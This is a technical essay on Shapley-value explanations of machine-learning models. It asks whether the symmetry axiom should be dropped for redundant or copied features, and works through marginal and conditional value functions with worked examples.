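# Dropping the symmetry axiom in Shapley-value explanations when input features are redundant

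## How Shapley values divide a prediction among features

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a total among the participants who produced it. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can achieve together. Machine-learning researchers later adopted it to explain a model's predictions. Here the players are the model's input features (a loan applicant's income, age and so on), the total is the prediction, and each feature's share is the amount by which it moved the prediction away from the average. Shapley derived the rule from a few axioms. Some researchers who work with models whose features repeat each other's information object to one of these axioms, symmetry.

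### Credit as an average over orderings

A cooperative game consists of a set of players $N=\{1,\dots,n\}$ and a value function $v$, which assigns a number $v(S)$ to every set $S$ of players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work, so $v(S)$ is the profit when exactly the employees in $S$ come. Suppose the owner knows the profit for every possible set of employees and wants to pay people according to what they contribute. This is difficult because what one employee adds depends on who else is there.

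Shapley's solution is to imagine the team assembling one player at a time. Each player who arrives receives the amount by which $v$ changes at that moment, and the player's credit is the average of this amount over all $n!$ possible orders of arrival. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In symbols, if $\pi$ is an ordering and $P_i(\pi)$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in it, the credit of player $i$ is

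$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(P_i(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose two players have $v(\varnothing)=0$, $v(1)=4$, $v(2)=2$ and $v(1,2)=10$. If player 1 arrives first, it adds 4 and player 2 adds the remaining 6. If player 2 arrives first, it adds 2 and player 1 adds 8. Averaging over the two orders gives player 1 a credit of $(4+8)/2=6$ and player 2 a credit of $(6+2)/2=4$, which sum to 10. The players achieve 4 and 2 on their own, and the other 4 comes from their interaction, which the Shapley value splits equally between them.

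Many papers write the formula as a sum over sets of players instead of orderings:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big].$$

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use a counting argument to show that the two versions agree. The members of $S$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways ahead of player $i$, and the remaining players in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways behind. The fraction in the set version is therefore the probability that a random ordering puts exactly the members of $S$ before $i$. With three players, player 1 comes first in a third of the orderings, last in another third, and directly after player 2 alone in a sixth. The set version is compact, but the ordering version is more useful here because it makes explicit the assumption that every ordering counts equally.

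### The four axioms

Averaging over orderings is a plausible way to share out a total, but there are others, and the case for this one rests on the axioms. To read them as statements about a model, let $v(S)$ stand for the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known (what "expected" means here turns out to be contentious). Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, list the axioms in this form:

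- Efficiency: $\sum_i\phi_i(v)=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. The features' credits add up exactly to the prediction minus the average prediction.
- Linearity: $\phi_i(\alpha u+\beta v)=\alpha\,\phi_i(u)+\beta\,\phi_i(v)$ for any games $u,v$ and numbers $\alpha,\beta$. If a model is a weighted average of smaller models, its credits are the same weighted average of theirs.
- Null player: $\phi_i(v)=0$ if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$. A feature that never changes the expected prediction, whatever else is known, gets nothing.
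- Symmetry: $\phi_i(v)=\phi_j(v)$ if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every $S$ containing neither. Two features that would change the expected prediction by the same amount in any company get the same credit.

Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one rule satisfies all of these for every game, namely the average over orderings. (His own list had three entries. As Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, an encyclopedia article, sets them out, the efficiency axiom there covers any group $T$ that does all the work, in the sense that $v(S)=v(S\cap T)$ for every $S$, and requires the members of $T$ to share $v(T)$ among themselves. Players outside such a group get nothing, so a separate null-player axiom is unnecessary.)

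The proof that these axioms determine the credits shows where symmetry is needed. For any non-empty set $T$ of players, let $u_T$ be the game that has value 1 if everyone in $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ never change the value, so the null-player axiom gives them zero. Players inside $T$ are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal credits, and efficiency makes those credits sum to 1, so each receives $1/|T|$. Every game with $v(\varnothing)=0$ can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of these simple games, and by linearity its credits are the same weighted sum of theirs.

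The two-player game above breaks up as $v=4u_{\{1\}}+2u_{\{2\}}+4u_{\{1,2\}}$. The null-player and efficiency axioms alone give the first 4 to player 1 and the 2 to player 2. Symmetry splits the last 4, which the players earn jointly, into 2 each. Without symmetry, the remaining axioms still require the two shares to add up to 4, but they allow an unequal split. For example, always letting player 1 arrive first gives all of the joint 4 to player 2, for total credits of 4 and 6. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes the general point that uniqueness depends on the whole set of axioms, since giving up any one of them allows other attributions. So Shapley values, often advertised as "the unique fair explanation", are unique only for someone who accepts symmetry along with the other axioms.

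### What it means for a feature to be unknown

A trained model generally cannot run with only some of its inputs, so, as Chen and colleagues stress, it does not define a game until someone chooses what to substitute for the missing features. The simplest choice is a fixed baseline such as zero, but the resulting credit can then depend on how a feature is coded. In one of their examples, two equivalent linear models code gender in opposite directions, and the credit for being male is 0 under one coding and −10 under the other. Most practitioners instead average the model's output over many replacement values, and the dispute is about where to draw those values from.

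Write $x$ for the input whose prediction needs explaining, $x_S$ for its values on the features in $S$, and $X$ for a random draw from the data. The marginal value function fills in the unknown features from their overall distribution, ignoring how they relate to the known ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big],$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of features outside $S$. The conditional value function fills them in from their distribution given the known ones:

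$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent of one another. Once they are related, the gap can be large, and a model that ignores one of its inputs shows why. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) uses $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, which never reads $x_2$. To put numbers on it, suppose both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the input to explain is $x_1=x_2=1$. The two games are then:

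| Features known | Marginal $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Under the marginal value function, $x_1$ gets a credit of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. Under the conditional value function, $x_1$ gets 0.6 and $x_2$ gets 0.4, because learning that $x_2=1$ makes a high $x_1$ likely and so raises the expected prediction to 0.8. Giving $x_2$ this credit doesn't violate the null-player axiom. As *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out, the axioms apply to the game $v$, not the model $f$, and $x_2$ is not a null player in the conditional game.

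The purpose of an explanation determines whether a credit of 0.4 for a feature the model does not use is a defect. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that does not take body mass index as an input. Body mass index still gets a large conditional Shapley value because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model does use. This is misleading for someone debugging the model, but it is what someone needs to see when checking whether a model relies on a protected characteristic through its correlates.

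The marginal value function evaluates the model on inputs that could not occur. Frye and colleagues give an example from census data, where a person whose marital status is "never married" may receive the randomly drawn relationship "husband". The model's output for such a person is an untested extrapolation. The conditional value function avoids these combinations but is much harder to compute, since it needs the distribution of the unknown features given every possible set of known ones, and the data rarely contain enough matching rows. For example, Chen and colleagues observe that hardly anyone in a data set is exactly 5.879 feet tall. Analysts therefore have to fit further models to estimate the conditional averages, and errors in those models carry over into the credits.

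Researchers have not settled on the marginal or the conditional value function, or even agreed on which is the usual one. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the marginal value function the most common, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional formulation standard. Both cite the 2017 paper in which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, the method that popularized Shapley explanations. The confusion began with that paper, which, according to Chen and colleagues, defined the game with conditional expectations and then suggested marginal ones as a substitute because conditional ones are difficult to compute. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, reports that recent releases of widely used implementations default to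 the marginal version, and treats the two versions as answers to different questions. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, had already argued that the choice should depend on the application. Their description of marginal values as true to the model and conditional values as true to the data is still used.

Whether two features are interchangeable depends on the game, so the same pair in the same model may be interchangeable under one value function but not another. Frye and colleagues, who proposed giving up symmetry in model explanations, use the conditional value function throughout because they argue that an explanation has to get the correlations right before it can be used to learn anything about causes.

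### One prediction or a whole data set

The attributions described so far are local, meaning that each explains the model's output for a single input. Often we want a global attribution, which shows how much the model depends on each feature across all the data. Averaging the local credits does not provide this. Under the conditional value function, $v(S)$ averages to the mean prediction for every set $S$, so each feature's positive and negative credits cancel and its average credit is zero.

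One way to avoid this cancellation is to explain the probability that a classifier assigns to each data point's true class and average the credits over the data, as Frye and colleagues do. The averaged credits add up to the model's accuracy (the accuracy of guessing labels at random according to the model's probabilities) minus the accuracy of the same guessing with none of the features known. *SAGE*, the method of *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), also divides the model's performance among features, but it defines the global game directly. The value of a set of features is the negative of the model's average loss when it has only those features, so a feature earns credit by reducing the loss.

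It is also possible to leave the true outcomes out of it and ask what makes the model's own output vary. Gnasso scores a set $S$ by how closely the conditional average given $S$ tracks the full prediction:

$$V(S)=-\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S])^2\big].$$

$V(S)$ is minus the variance of $f(X)$ when no feature is known and 0 when all are, so the credits divide up the variance. Engineers who study how uncertain inputs affect simulations arrived at the same credits using a different value function, $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_S])$ for a model output $Y$. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) attributes this function to a 2014 proposal by Art Owen. When $Y=f(X)$, it differs from $V(S)$ only by a constant, which cancels when we calculate how much value each feature adds. Divided by the total variance, the credits are called Shapley effects. *Shapley effects for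 sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) recommends them for ranking inputs because they are never negative and sum to one, even when the inputs are correlated.

Global Shapley values can also give credit to features the model does not read. In the example with correlation 0.8, knowing $x_2$ alone accounts for $0.8^2=0.64$ of the variance of a model that reads only $x_1$, and the Shapley effects are 0.68 for $x_1$ and 0.32 for $x_2$. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) cites this kind of result as a reason against using Shapley values to select features, because an irrelevant variable can receive a sizable score. The null-player axiom does not prevent this, for the same reason as in the local case. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) states that, for games about goodness of fit, the axiom assigns zero only to features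 that never improve the fit of any set, and $x_2$ does improve the fit when no other feature is known.

Frye and colleagues propose dropping symmetry, one of the four axioms. The axiom matters when features are redundant, meaning that their information about the prediction overlaps. If two features carry the same information, they are interchangeable in the conditional game, so they must receive equal credit, even if one causes the other or the model uses only one of them.

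## What the symmetry axiom requires of redundant features

The symmetry axiom applies to features $i$ and $j$ when $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every set $S$ containing neither. This condition is not defined in terms of redundancy, and features that carry the same information do not always meet it.

### When the condition holds under the conditional value function

Frye and colleagues work out what the condition means for a classifier. Let $f_y(x)$ be the probability that the model assigns to class $y$, and imagine that the model draws a predicted label $\hat y$ with these probabilities, so that $f_y(x)=p(\hat y=y\mid x)$. Suppose we know the features in $S$ and also feature $i$, and let $R$ be all the others, including $j$. The conditional value function is then

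$$v(S\cup\{i\})=\int p(x'_R\mid x_{S\cup i})\;p(\hat y=y\mid x_{S\cup i},x'_R)\;dx'_R.$$

The first factor is the probability that the unknown features take the values $x'_R$, given what we know. The second is the model's output if they do. By the law of total probability, the integral is just $p(\hat y=y\mid x_{S\cup i})$. The same steps work for $j$, so the axiom's condition becomes

$$p(\hat y=y\mid x_{S\cup i})=p(\hat y=y\mid x_{S\cup j})\quad\text{for every } S.$$

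In other words, someone who already knows $x_S$ would expect the same output after learning $x_i$ as after learning $x_j$. This simplification works only with the conditional value function. Under the marginal value function, the first factor is $p(x'_R)$, which does not depend on the known features, so the integral no longer measures what they reveal about the output.

The condition holds trivially if the model's output is unrelated to either feature, but then the null-player axiom already gives both zero. More commonly, according to Frye and colleagues, the two features are bijectively related, meaning that each value of one goes with exactly one value of the other. Temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit is an example. Learning that it is 20°C is the same as learning that it is 68°F, so the conditional averages agree for every $S$, whatever the model does with its inputs.

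If only one of two features determines the other, the symmetry axiom generally doesn't require equal credit for them. A person's age determines whether they are over 65, but knowing that they are over 65 doesn't determine their age, so the expected output generally depends on which of the two features is known. Frye and colleagues object to the axiom when $x_i$ is a deterministic cause of $x_j$ and one might want to give $x_i$ all the credit. The axiom directly requires an even split in that case if $x_j$ also determines $x_i$.

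### Two copies and an independent feature

In a simple example, three features have mean zero, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are always equal, and $X_3$ is independent of both. The model is $f=2x_1+x_3$, so it never uses $x_2$, and the input is $(1,1,1)$. The prediction is 3 and the average prediction is 0, which leaves 3 to divide among the features.

| Features known | Marginal $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
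| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 2 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 2 |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1,x_2$ | 2 | 2 |
| $x_1,x_3$ | 3 | 3 |
| $x_2,x_3$ | 1 | 3 |
| all | 3 | 3 |

The two games differ only when $x_2$ is known and $x_1$ is not, because only the conditional value function infers $x_1=1$ from $x_2=1$.

The symmetry axiom applies to $x_1$ and $x_2$ if adding either one gives the same value, both when nothing else is known and when $x_3$ is known. In the conditional game, each has a value of 2 alone and 3 together with $x_3$, so the axiom requires equal credit. Whichever copy is added first contributes 2 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets an average credit of 1. Since $x_3$ always adds 1, the credits are $(1,1,1)$.

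In the marginal game, the same comparisons give 2 against 0 and 3 against 1, so the copies are not interchangeable. The symmetry axiom therefore doesn't require equal credit, even though the two features are identical in the data. Feature $x_2$ is a null player, and the credits are $(2,0,1)$.

It helps to write both games in terms of the simple games $u_T$ from the uniqueness proof. The marginal game is $2u_{\{1\}}+u_{\{3\}}$. Every term belongs to a single feature, so the other three axioms fix the credits and $(2,0,1)$ remains the only answer after dropping symmetry. The conditional game is

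$$2u_{\{1\}}+2u_{\{2\}}-2u_{\{1,2\}}+u_{\{3\}}.$$

The $-2$ is the interaction between the copies, and it corrects for counting the same information twice. Symmetry splits it into $-1$ for each copy, leaving each with $2-1=1$. Without symmetry, the $-2$ can be split in other ways.

So it matters a great deal for this debate whether the conditional value function is the right one. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that it is not. They object that it gives credit to inputs the model doesn't use, and they defend the marginal version on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the corresponding features affect one another in the world. If we set some inputs by hand and leave the rest alone, the expected output is the marginal expectation:

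$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})],$$

where $do$ is Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention. Someone who accepts this argument has no reason to change the axioms in order to handle $f=2x_1+x_3$.

Copies can still be interchangeable in a marginal game if the model uses both of them in the same way. The model $x_1+x_2+x_3$ gives the same output as $2x_1+x_3$ on all real data, but its marginal credits are $(1,1,1)$. The symmetry axiom doesn't affect these credits, because the marginal game of a model that adds separate functions of its inputs contains only single-feature terms. Under the marginal value function, symmetry affects the credits only if the model combines features in some other way, such as by multiplying them.

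### Symmetry of the model's formula

A formula can be symmetric in a different sense, that swapping two inputs leaves its output unchanged. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) used such a formula, in an example restated by Janzing and colleagues, to argue that Shapley explanations violate symmetry. The model is $f=x_1+x_2$, and the features are independent, so both value functions give the same game. Each feature is either 1 or 2, with $P(X_1=2)=p$ and $P(X_2=2)=q$. At the input $(2,2)$, the credits are $1-p$ for $x_1$ and $1-q$ for $x_2$. These differ whenever $p\neq q$, although the formula is symmetric and both features have the value 2.

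Suppose $p=0.9$ and $q=0.5$. The features then average 1.9 and 1.5, so the average prediction is 3.4. Learning $x_1=2$ raises the expected prediction to 3.5, while learning $x_2=2$ raises it to 3.9. The credits are therefore 0.1 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$.

Janzing and colleagues don't regard this as a problem, because a value farther from its mean does more to move the prediction away from the mean prediction, and a value at its mean doesn't move it. They also point out that the axiom holds for the game, where the two features are not interchangeable because $x_1+\mathbb{E}[X_2]$ differs from $x_2+\mathbb{E}[X_1]$.

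I find no violation when the formula-level axiom is stated with its full condition. In the version that compares an input with a fixed baseline, the axiom requires equal credit only if the two features have equal input values and equal baseline values. Here the averages 1.9 and 1.5 serve as the baselines, and they differ, so the axiom does not require equal credit. If $p=q$, the credits are equal too.

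A model's formula is a poor guide to whether Shapley's symmetry axiom applies to two features. In the conditional game for $2x_1+x_3$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are interchangeable even though swapping them changes the formula. Swapping them leaves $x_1+x_2$ unchanged, but at $(2,2)$ they are interchangeable only if they have the same average.

### Interchangeable features that are not redundant

The axiom also covers features that share no information. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent with mean zero and the model is $x_1+x_2$. At the input $(1,1)$, each feature raises the expected prediction by 1 whether or not the other is known, so each gets a credit of 1, which is the sensible result. At $(1,2)$ the features are no longer interchangeable, although the relationship between them is the same. Frye and colleagues interpret the axiom's condition as meaning that the features contain identical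 information about the model's output, but for a single input and class it only requires certain averages to match.

Such matches can occur at every input. Let the model be $f=x_1x_2$, where each feature is independently $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Knowing one feature reveals nothing about the product, so $v(\{1\})=v(\{2\})=0$ at every input. The features are always interchangeable, but neither of the two situations that Frye and colleagues describe applies, because the model depends on both features and neither feature determines the other. At $(1,1)$ the prediction is 1, which comes entirely from the interaction. The Shapley value gives each feature $1/2$.

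The equal split for the product $x_1x_2$ depends on the symmetry axiom, because the other three axioms only require the two credits to add up to 1. For the sum $x_1+x_2$, those three axioms already give each feature a credit of 1. An even split seems right for the product, as it would for two keys that are both needed to open a safe. Dropping the axiom because of redundant features also removes the guarantee of an even split in cases like this one.

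### Near-copies

Features in real data are more often close to being copies than exact copies. Go back to $f=2x_1+x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, but now let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be jointly normal with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Knowing only $x_2=1$, we expect $x_1$ to be $\rho$, so the conditional value of $x_2$ alone is $2\rho$, against 2 for $x_1$ alone. The condition for symmetry fails whenever $\rho<1$, however close the copies are. The credits are

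$$(2-\rho,\;\rho,\;1).$$

The conditional credits are $(1.2,0.8,1)$ at a correlation of 0.8 and $(1.01,0.99,1)$ at 0.99. The marginal credits are $(2,0,1)$ at every correlation, including 1.

The axiom doesn't require equal credit here, but it still affects the result. The conditional game is $2u_{\{1\}}+2\rho u_{\{2\}}-2\rho u_{\{1,2\}}+u_{\{3\}}$, and the credits above come from splitting the overlap of $-2\rho$ evenly between features 1 and 2. Dropping symmetry therefore matters for near-copies too, because the axiom, together with linearity, applies to the overlap even when the features as a whole are not interchangeable.

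More generally, near-interchangeable features get nearly equal credit. If we pair each ordering with the one that swaps $i$ and $j$, the Shapley formula gives

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\Big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\Big].$$

The weights sum to 1, so the difference in credit is a weighted average of the amounts by which the axiom's condition fails. If all of these amounts are between -0.05 and 0.05, the credits differ by at most 0.05.

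Highly correlated features don't always get similar credit. Suppose one feature is the temperature to a tenth of a degree and another is the same temperature rounded down to a whole degree. Over an ordinary range of weather, their correlation is above 0.99. But if the model's output is the tenths digit, and all ten digits are equally likely at each whole degree, the rounded temperature gives no information about the output and gets no credit. Similar credit depends on overlap in the features' information about the prediction, which can be absent even when the features themselves are almost identical.

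Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and calculated global Shapley values under both the marginal and conditional value functions. The marginal values showed that the model depends strongly on marital status, more than on the person's relationship within the household. The conditional values gave the two features equal credit, which Frye and colleagues attribute to their tight correlation. The features are not exact copies, so this equality is an empirical finding that the symmetry axiom didn't guarantee.

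### Redundancy-collapse consistency

One could instead make the treatment of near-copies an explicit requirement. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose "redundancy-collapse consistency" as one of four axioms for reliable explanations. They model redundancy as

$$x_j=\alpha x_i+\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is independent noise with mean zero and $\alpha$ approaches 1 as the features become copies. There are then two explanations to compare. One is the original explanation with the credit of $x_j$ deleted. The other is a new explanation, calculated after merging $x_i$ and $x_j$ into one feature. The axiom requires the distance between them to go to zero as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

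This requirement conflicts with an equal split. Merging the copies in $f=2x_1+x_3$ leaves a two-feature model with credits $(2,1)$, but deleting the second copy's credit from the conditional explanation $(1,1,1)$ leaves $(1,1)$. More generally, if merging exact copies changes neither the prediction nor the average, efficiency makes the credits add up to the same total before and after the merger. Deleting a credit can then produce the merged explanation only if that credit was already zero.

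An appendix to the paper, however, describes the same requirement as equal credit for redundant features. For a rule that satisfies efficiency, the two versions are incompatible unless the copies deserve no credit. The inconsistency also affects how Sengupta and colleagues interpret their experiments. When they duplicated a sensor channel in activity-recognition data, integrated gradients (an attribution method based on a model's derivatives) gave 0.42 to the original and 0.40 to the duplicate, and SHAP gave 0.33 and 0.31. They fault integrated gradients for splitting the credit, but by the appendix's standard a reliable method should produce a nearly equal split.

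Sengupta and colleagues also claim that exact Shapley explanations violate the requirement in general. A supporting lemma concerns DeepSHAP, an approximation for neural networks that fills in missing features from a background data set, as the marginal value function does. For the model $f=x_ix_j$ at an input where both features approach the value $c$, they find that the difference in credit approaches

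$$c\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X_j]-\mathbb{E}[X_i]\big).$$

The algebra is correct, but the difference is nonzero only if the features have different means in the background data. Exact copies have the same mean. Under the paper's model of redundancy, $\mathbb{E}[X_j]=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[X_i]$, so the means converge and the difference approaches zero as $\alpha$ approaches 1. The lemma therefore requires background data in which the features are not redundant in the assumed way.

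Whether the broader claim is true depends on the version of the requirement and on the value function. If the requirement is equal credit for exact copies, the symmetry axiom guarantees that exact Shapley values under the conditional value function satisfy it. Marginal Shapley values can violate it, as in $(2,0,1)$. If the requirement is the one with deletion, even the conditional values $(1,1,1)$ violate it.

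A more natural requirement would be to add the copies' credits together when merging them. Both $(1,1,1)$ and $(2,0,1)$ then become $(2,1)$, which agrees with the merged model. But conditional Shapley values can fail this test too when the copied feature interacts with another. Take $f=x_1x_3$, with $X_1$ and $X_3$ independent and of mean zero, at an input where both equal 1. Each gets a credit of $1/2$. Now add $X_2$, an exact copy of $X_1$. The prediction goes from 0 to 1 as soon as $x_3$ and at least one copy are known. So $x_3$ gets a credit of 1 in every ordering except the third in which it arrives before both copies. Averaged over the orderings, the credits are $1/6$ for each copy and $2/3$ for $x_3$. The copies receive equal credit, as the axiom requires, but their combined share falls from $1/2$ to $1/3$.

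## What equal credit hides, and what speaks for it

Suppose an ice-cream shop trains a model to predict its daily sales. One column of data holds the outdoor temperature, and another holds the reading from the shop's own thermometer, which is perfectly accurate, so the two columns are identical. The trained model uses only the thermometer column. Under the conditional value function, the symmetry axiom gives each column half of their joint credit. Whether this is a mistake depends on what we mean by a model depending on a column.

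### Three meanings of dependence

We might want to know which inputs the model's formula uses. The shop's model uses only the thermometer column, so warming the thermometer with a hairdryer would raise the prediction, but editing the temperature column would not change it.

We might instead ask which information is enough to predict the model's output. The two columns are equally good for this, because anyone who knows one knows the other.

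Or we might be asking what causes the outcome that the model predicts. Ice cream sales rise because of hot weather, not because of thermometer readings, so the temperature column should get the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

Janzing and colleagues separate the first question from the third. They use different symbols for an object's true features and for the algorithm's inputs, even though the two are normally the same. Their causal argument for the marginal value function concerns only the inputs, so the shop can't use it to learn what drives its sales.

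An equal split gives the column the formula uses too little credit for the formula's output and too much credit for causing sales. It correctly shows that the two columns are equally informative, but the amounts can still mislead because each column gets only half the credit for the shared information, even though either alone would supply all of it.

### Dilution by copies

We return to the model $f=2x_1+x_3$, at an input where every feature equals 1, and let $m$ columns carry the information in $x_1$. In the conditional game, the first of these columns to arrive adds 2 and the others add nothing. Each of the $m$ columns arrives first in $1/m$ of the orderings, so each gets a credit of $2/m$. The independent feature $x_3$ always adds 1.

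| Columns with the shared information | Credit of each | Credit of all together | Credit of $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |

With three or more copies, each copy ranks below $x_3$, although the information they share moves the prediction twice as far as $x_3$ does. An analyst who kept only the top-ranked feature would keep the wrong one. Global attributions have the same problem, but only with more copies. If every feature has variance 1, the output has variance 5, of which the shared information accounts for 4 and $x_3$ for 1. The Shapley effects are then $4/(5m)$ for each copy and $1/5$ for $x_3$, so each copy ranks below $x_3$ when there are five or more.

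Adding up the copies' credit, as a defender of equal credit might suggest, works only if the reader knows which columns belong together and the total doesn't change when copies are added. The total stays at 2 in this example, but it changes in other models. As the previous section showed for the product $f=x_1x_3$, adding a second copy of $x_1$ cuts the copies' combined share from $1/2$ to $1/3$. With $m$ copies, $x_3$ completes the product unless it arrives before all of them, so it gets $m/(m+1)$ and the copies split the remaining $1/(m+1)$. Nine copies would together receive a tenth of the credit, even though the prediction still depends on the two factors in the same way.

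### Credit to inputs the model never reads

As the model $f=x_1$ showed earlier, the conditional value function can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Janzing and colleagues, who object to this, supported their case by comparing the conditional and marginal value functions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone recordings of human activity. They took the correct attribution of feature $j$ to be $\alpha_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$, where $\alpha_j$ is the feature's weight, and concluded that the marginal version is better. This is weak evidence, because the marginal Shapley value of a linear model is exactly that expression. They had therefore already assumed that the goal is to find which inputs the formula uses. Someone who wanted to know what information predicts the output wouldn't count the conditional values as errors.

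Engineers who use Shapley effects to study simulations have the same complaint. For a model $Y=X_1$ and a second, unread input with correlation $\rho$, Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, give the Shapley effects as

$$\mathrm{Sh}_1=1-\frac{\rho^2}{2},\qquad \mathrm{Sh}_2=\frac{\rho^2}{2}.$$

The unread input's share is 0.125 at a correlation of 0.5 and approaches one half as the correlation approaches 1. Some authors call this "Shapley's joke". *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Foucault, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2023) lists two other names, "correlation distortion" and a violation of the "exclusion property", which requires zero importance for any input the model leaves out.

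The same problem affects inputs with nonzero weights. Herin and colleagues also analyze the model $Y=X_1+\beta X_2+X_3$, where only $X_2$ and $X_3$ are correlated. If $\beta=3$, their formulas give both inputs a share that approaches $8/17$ as the correlation approaches 1. The equal shares hide the fact that the model multiplies $X_2$ by three and $X_3$ by one.

Herin and colleagues accept that credit through correlation can be useful for ranking inputs by importance. They object to it when the aim is to find inputs that have no influence on the model, because the Shapley effects alone don't show whether the model uses an input.

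### Two models, one game

Dropping symmetry would not solve the problem of crediting copies that the model does not read. Suppose that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are exact copies, and compare the models $2x_1+x_3$ and $2x_2+x_3$. They give the same output for every input that can occur, so every conditional average of the output is also the same, and the two models have the same conditional game. A rule that calculates credits from this game alone must return the same credits for both models, even though they read different copies.

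| Model | Marginal Shapley | Conditional Shapley | Conditional, $x_1$ always before $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1+x_3$ | $(2,0,1)$ | $(1,1,1)$ | $(2,0,1)$ |
| $2x_2+x_3$ | $(0,2,1)$ | $(1,1,1)$ | $(2,0,1)$ |

Putting $x_1$ first happens to match what the first model uses, but it gives the same answer for the second model, where that answer is wrong. No other way of dropping symmetry would do better. I think this decisively limits what asymmetric credits can show when the copies are exact and the value function is conditional.

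The marginal value function can distinguish the models because it evaluates them at inputs where the copies differ, such as $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$. No such input occurs in the data. The difference between the models matters only if the copies could later have different values, for instance if the shop's thermometer breaks or someone changes one column on purpose.

Herin and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that no input is a deterministic function of the others. Without that assumption, their test would classify both $x_1$ and $x_2$ as unread, because the output can be written without $x_1$ or without $x_2$, but not with both left out.

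For near-copies, the games do differ. If the correlation is $\rho<1$ and the model is $2x_1+x_3$, then $x_2$ adds nothing when it comes last, while $x_1$ in the same position adds $2-2\rho$ at the input $(1,1,1)$. A rule could in principle use this difference to identify the feature the model reads, and the proportional marginal effects that Herin and colleagues propose do so. At a correlation of 0.99, however, the difference is only 0.02 in a prediction of 3, so a small error in estimating the conditional averages would hide it.

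We can't tell from near-copies which feature causes the other. Two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.8 can have the same joint distribution whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or something else causes both. The model and this distribution determine the conditional game, so the game is identical in all three cases. Crediting causes therefore requires causal knowledge from outside the game.

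### The case for neutrality

The same fact supports the symmetry axiom. Suppose swapping two features leaves the game unchanged, and a rule assigns credit using only the game, not the features' names. The rule must then return the same credits after the swap. But the swap also exchanges the two features' credits, so those credits must be equal. Anyone who gives one copy more credit is therefore relying on something outside the game, such as a causal diagram or the dates of the measurements. Without such knowledge, an unequal split is arbitrary, and two analysts could publish opposite explanations of the same model.

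Herin and colleagues quote Shapley's description of his value as an a priori assessment "based on either ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players". They describe the uniform weights on orderings as the maximum-entropy choice, meaning the one that assumes the least about which orderings are more likely.

Equal credit is justified if the shop doesn't know how its two columns arose, since it then has no grounds for preferring either. It is also justified if the shop only wants to know how informative the columns are, since it should then disregard how they arose. Only the second reason can apply here, because the shop knows that the weather moves the thermometer and not the reverse.

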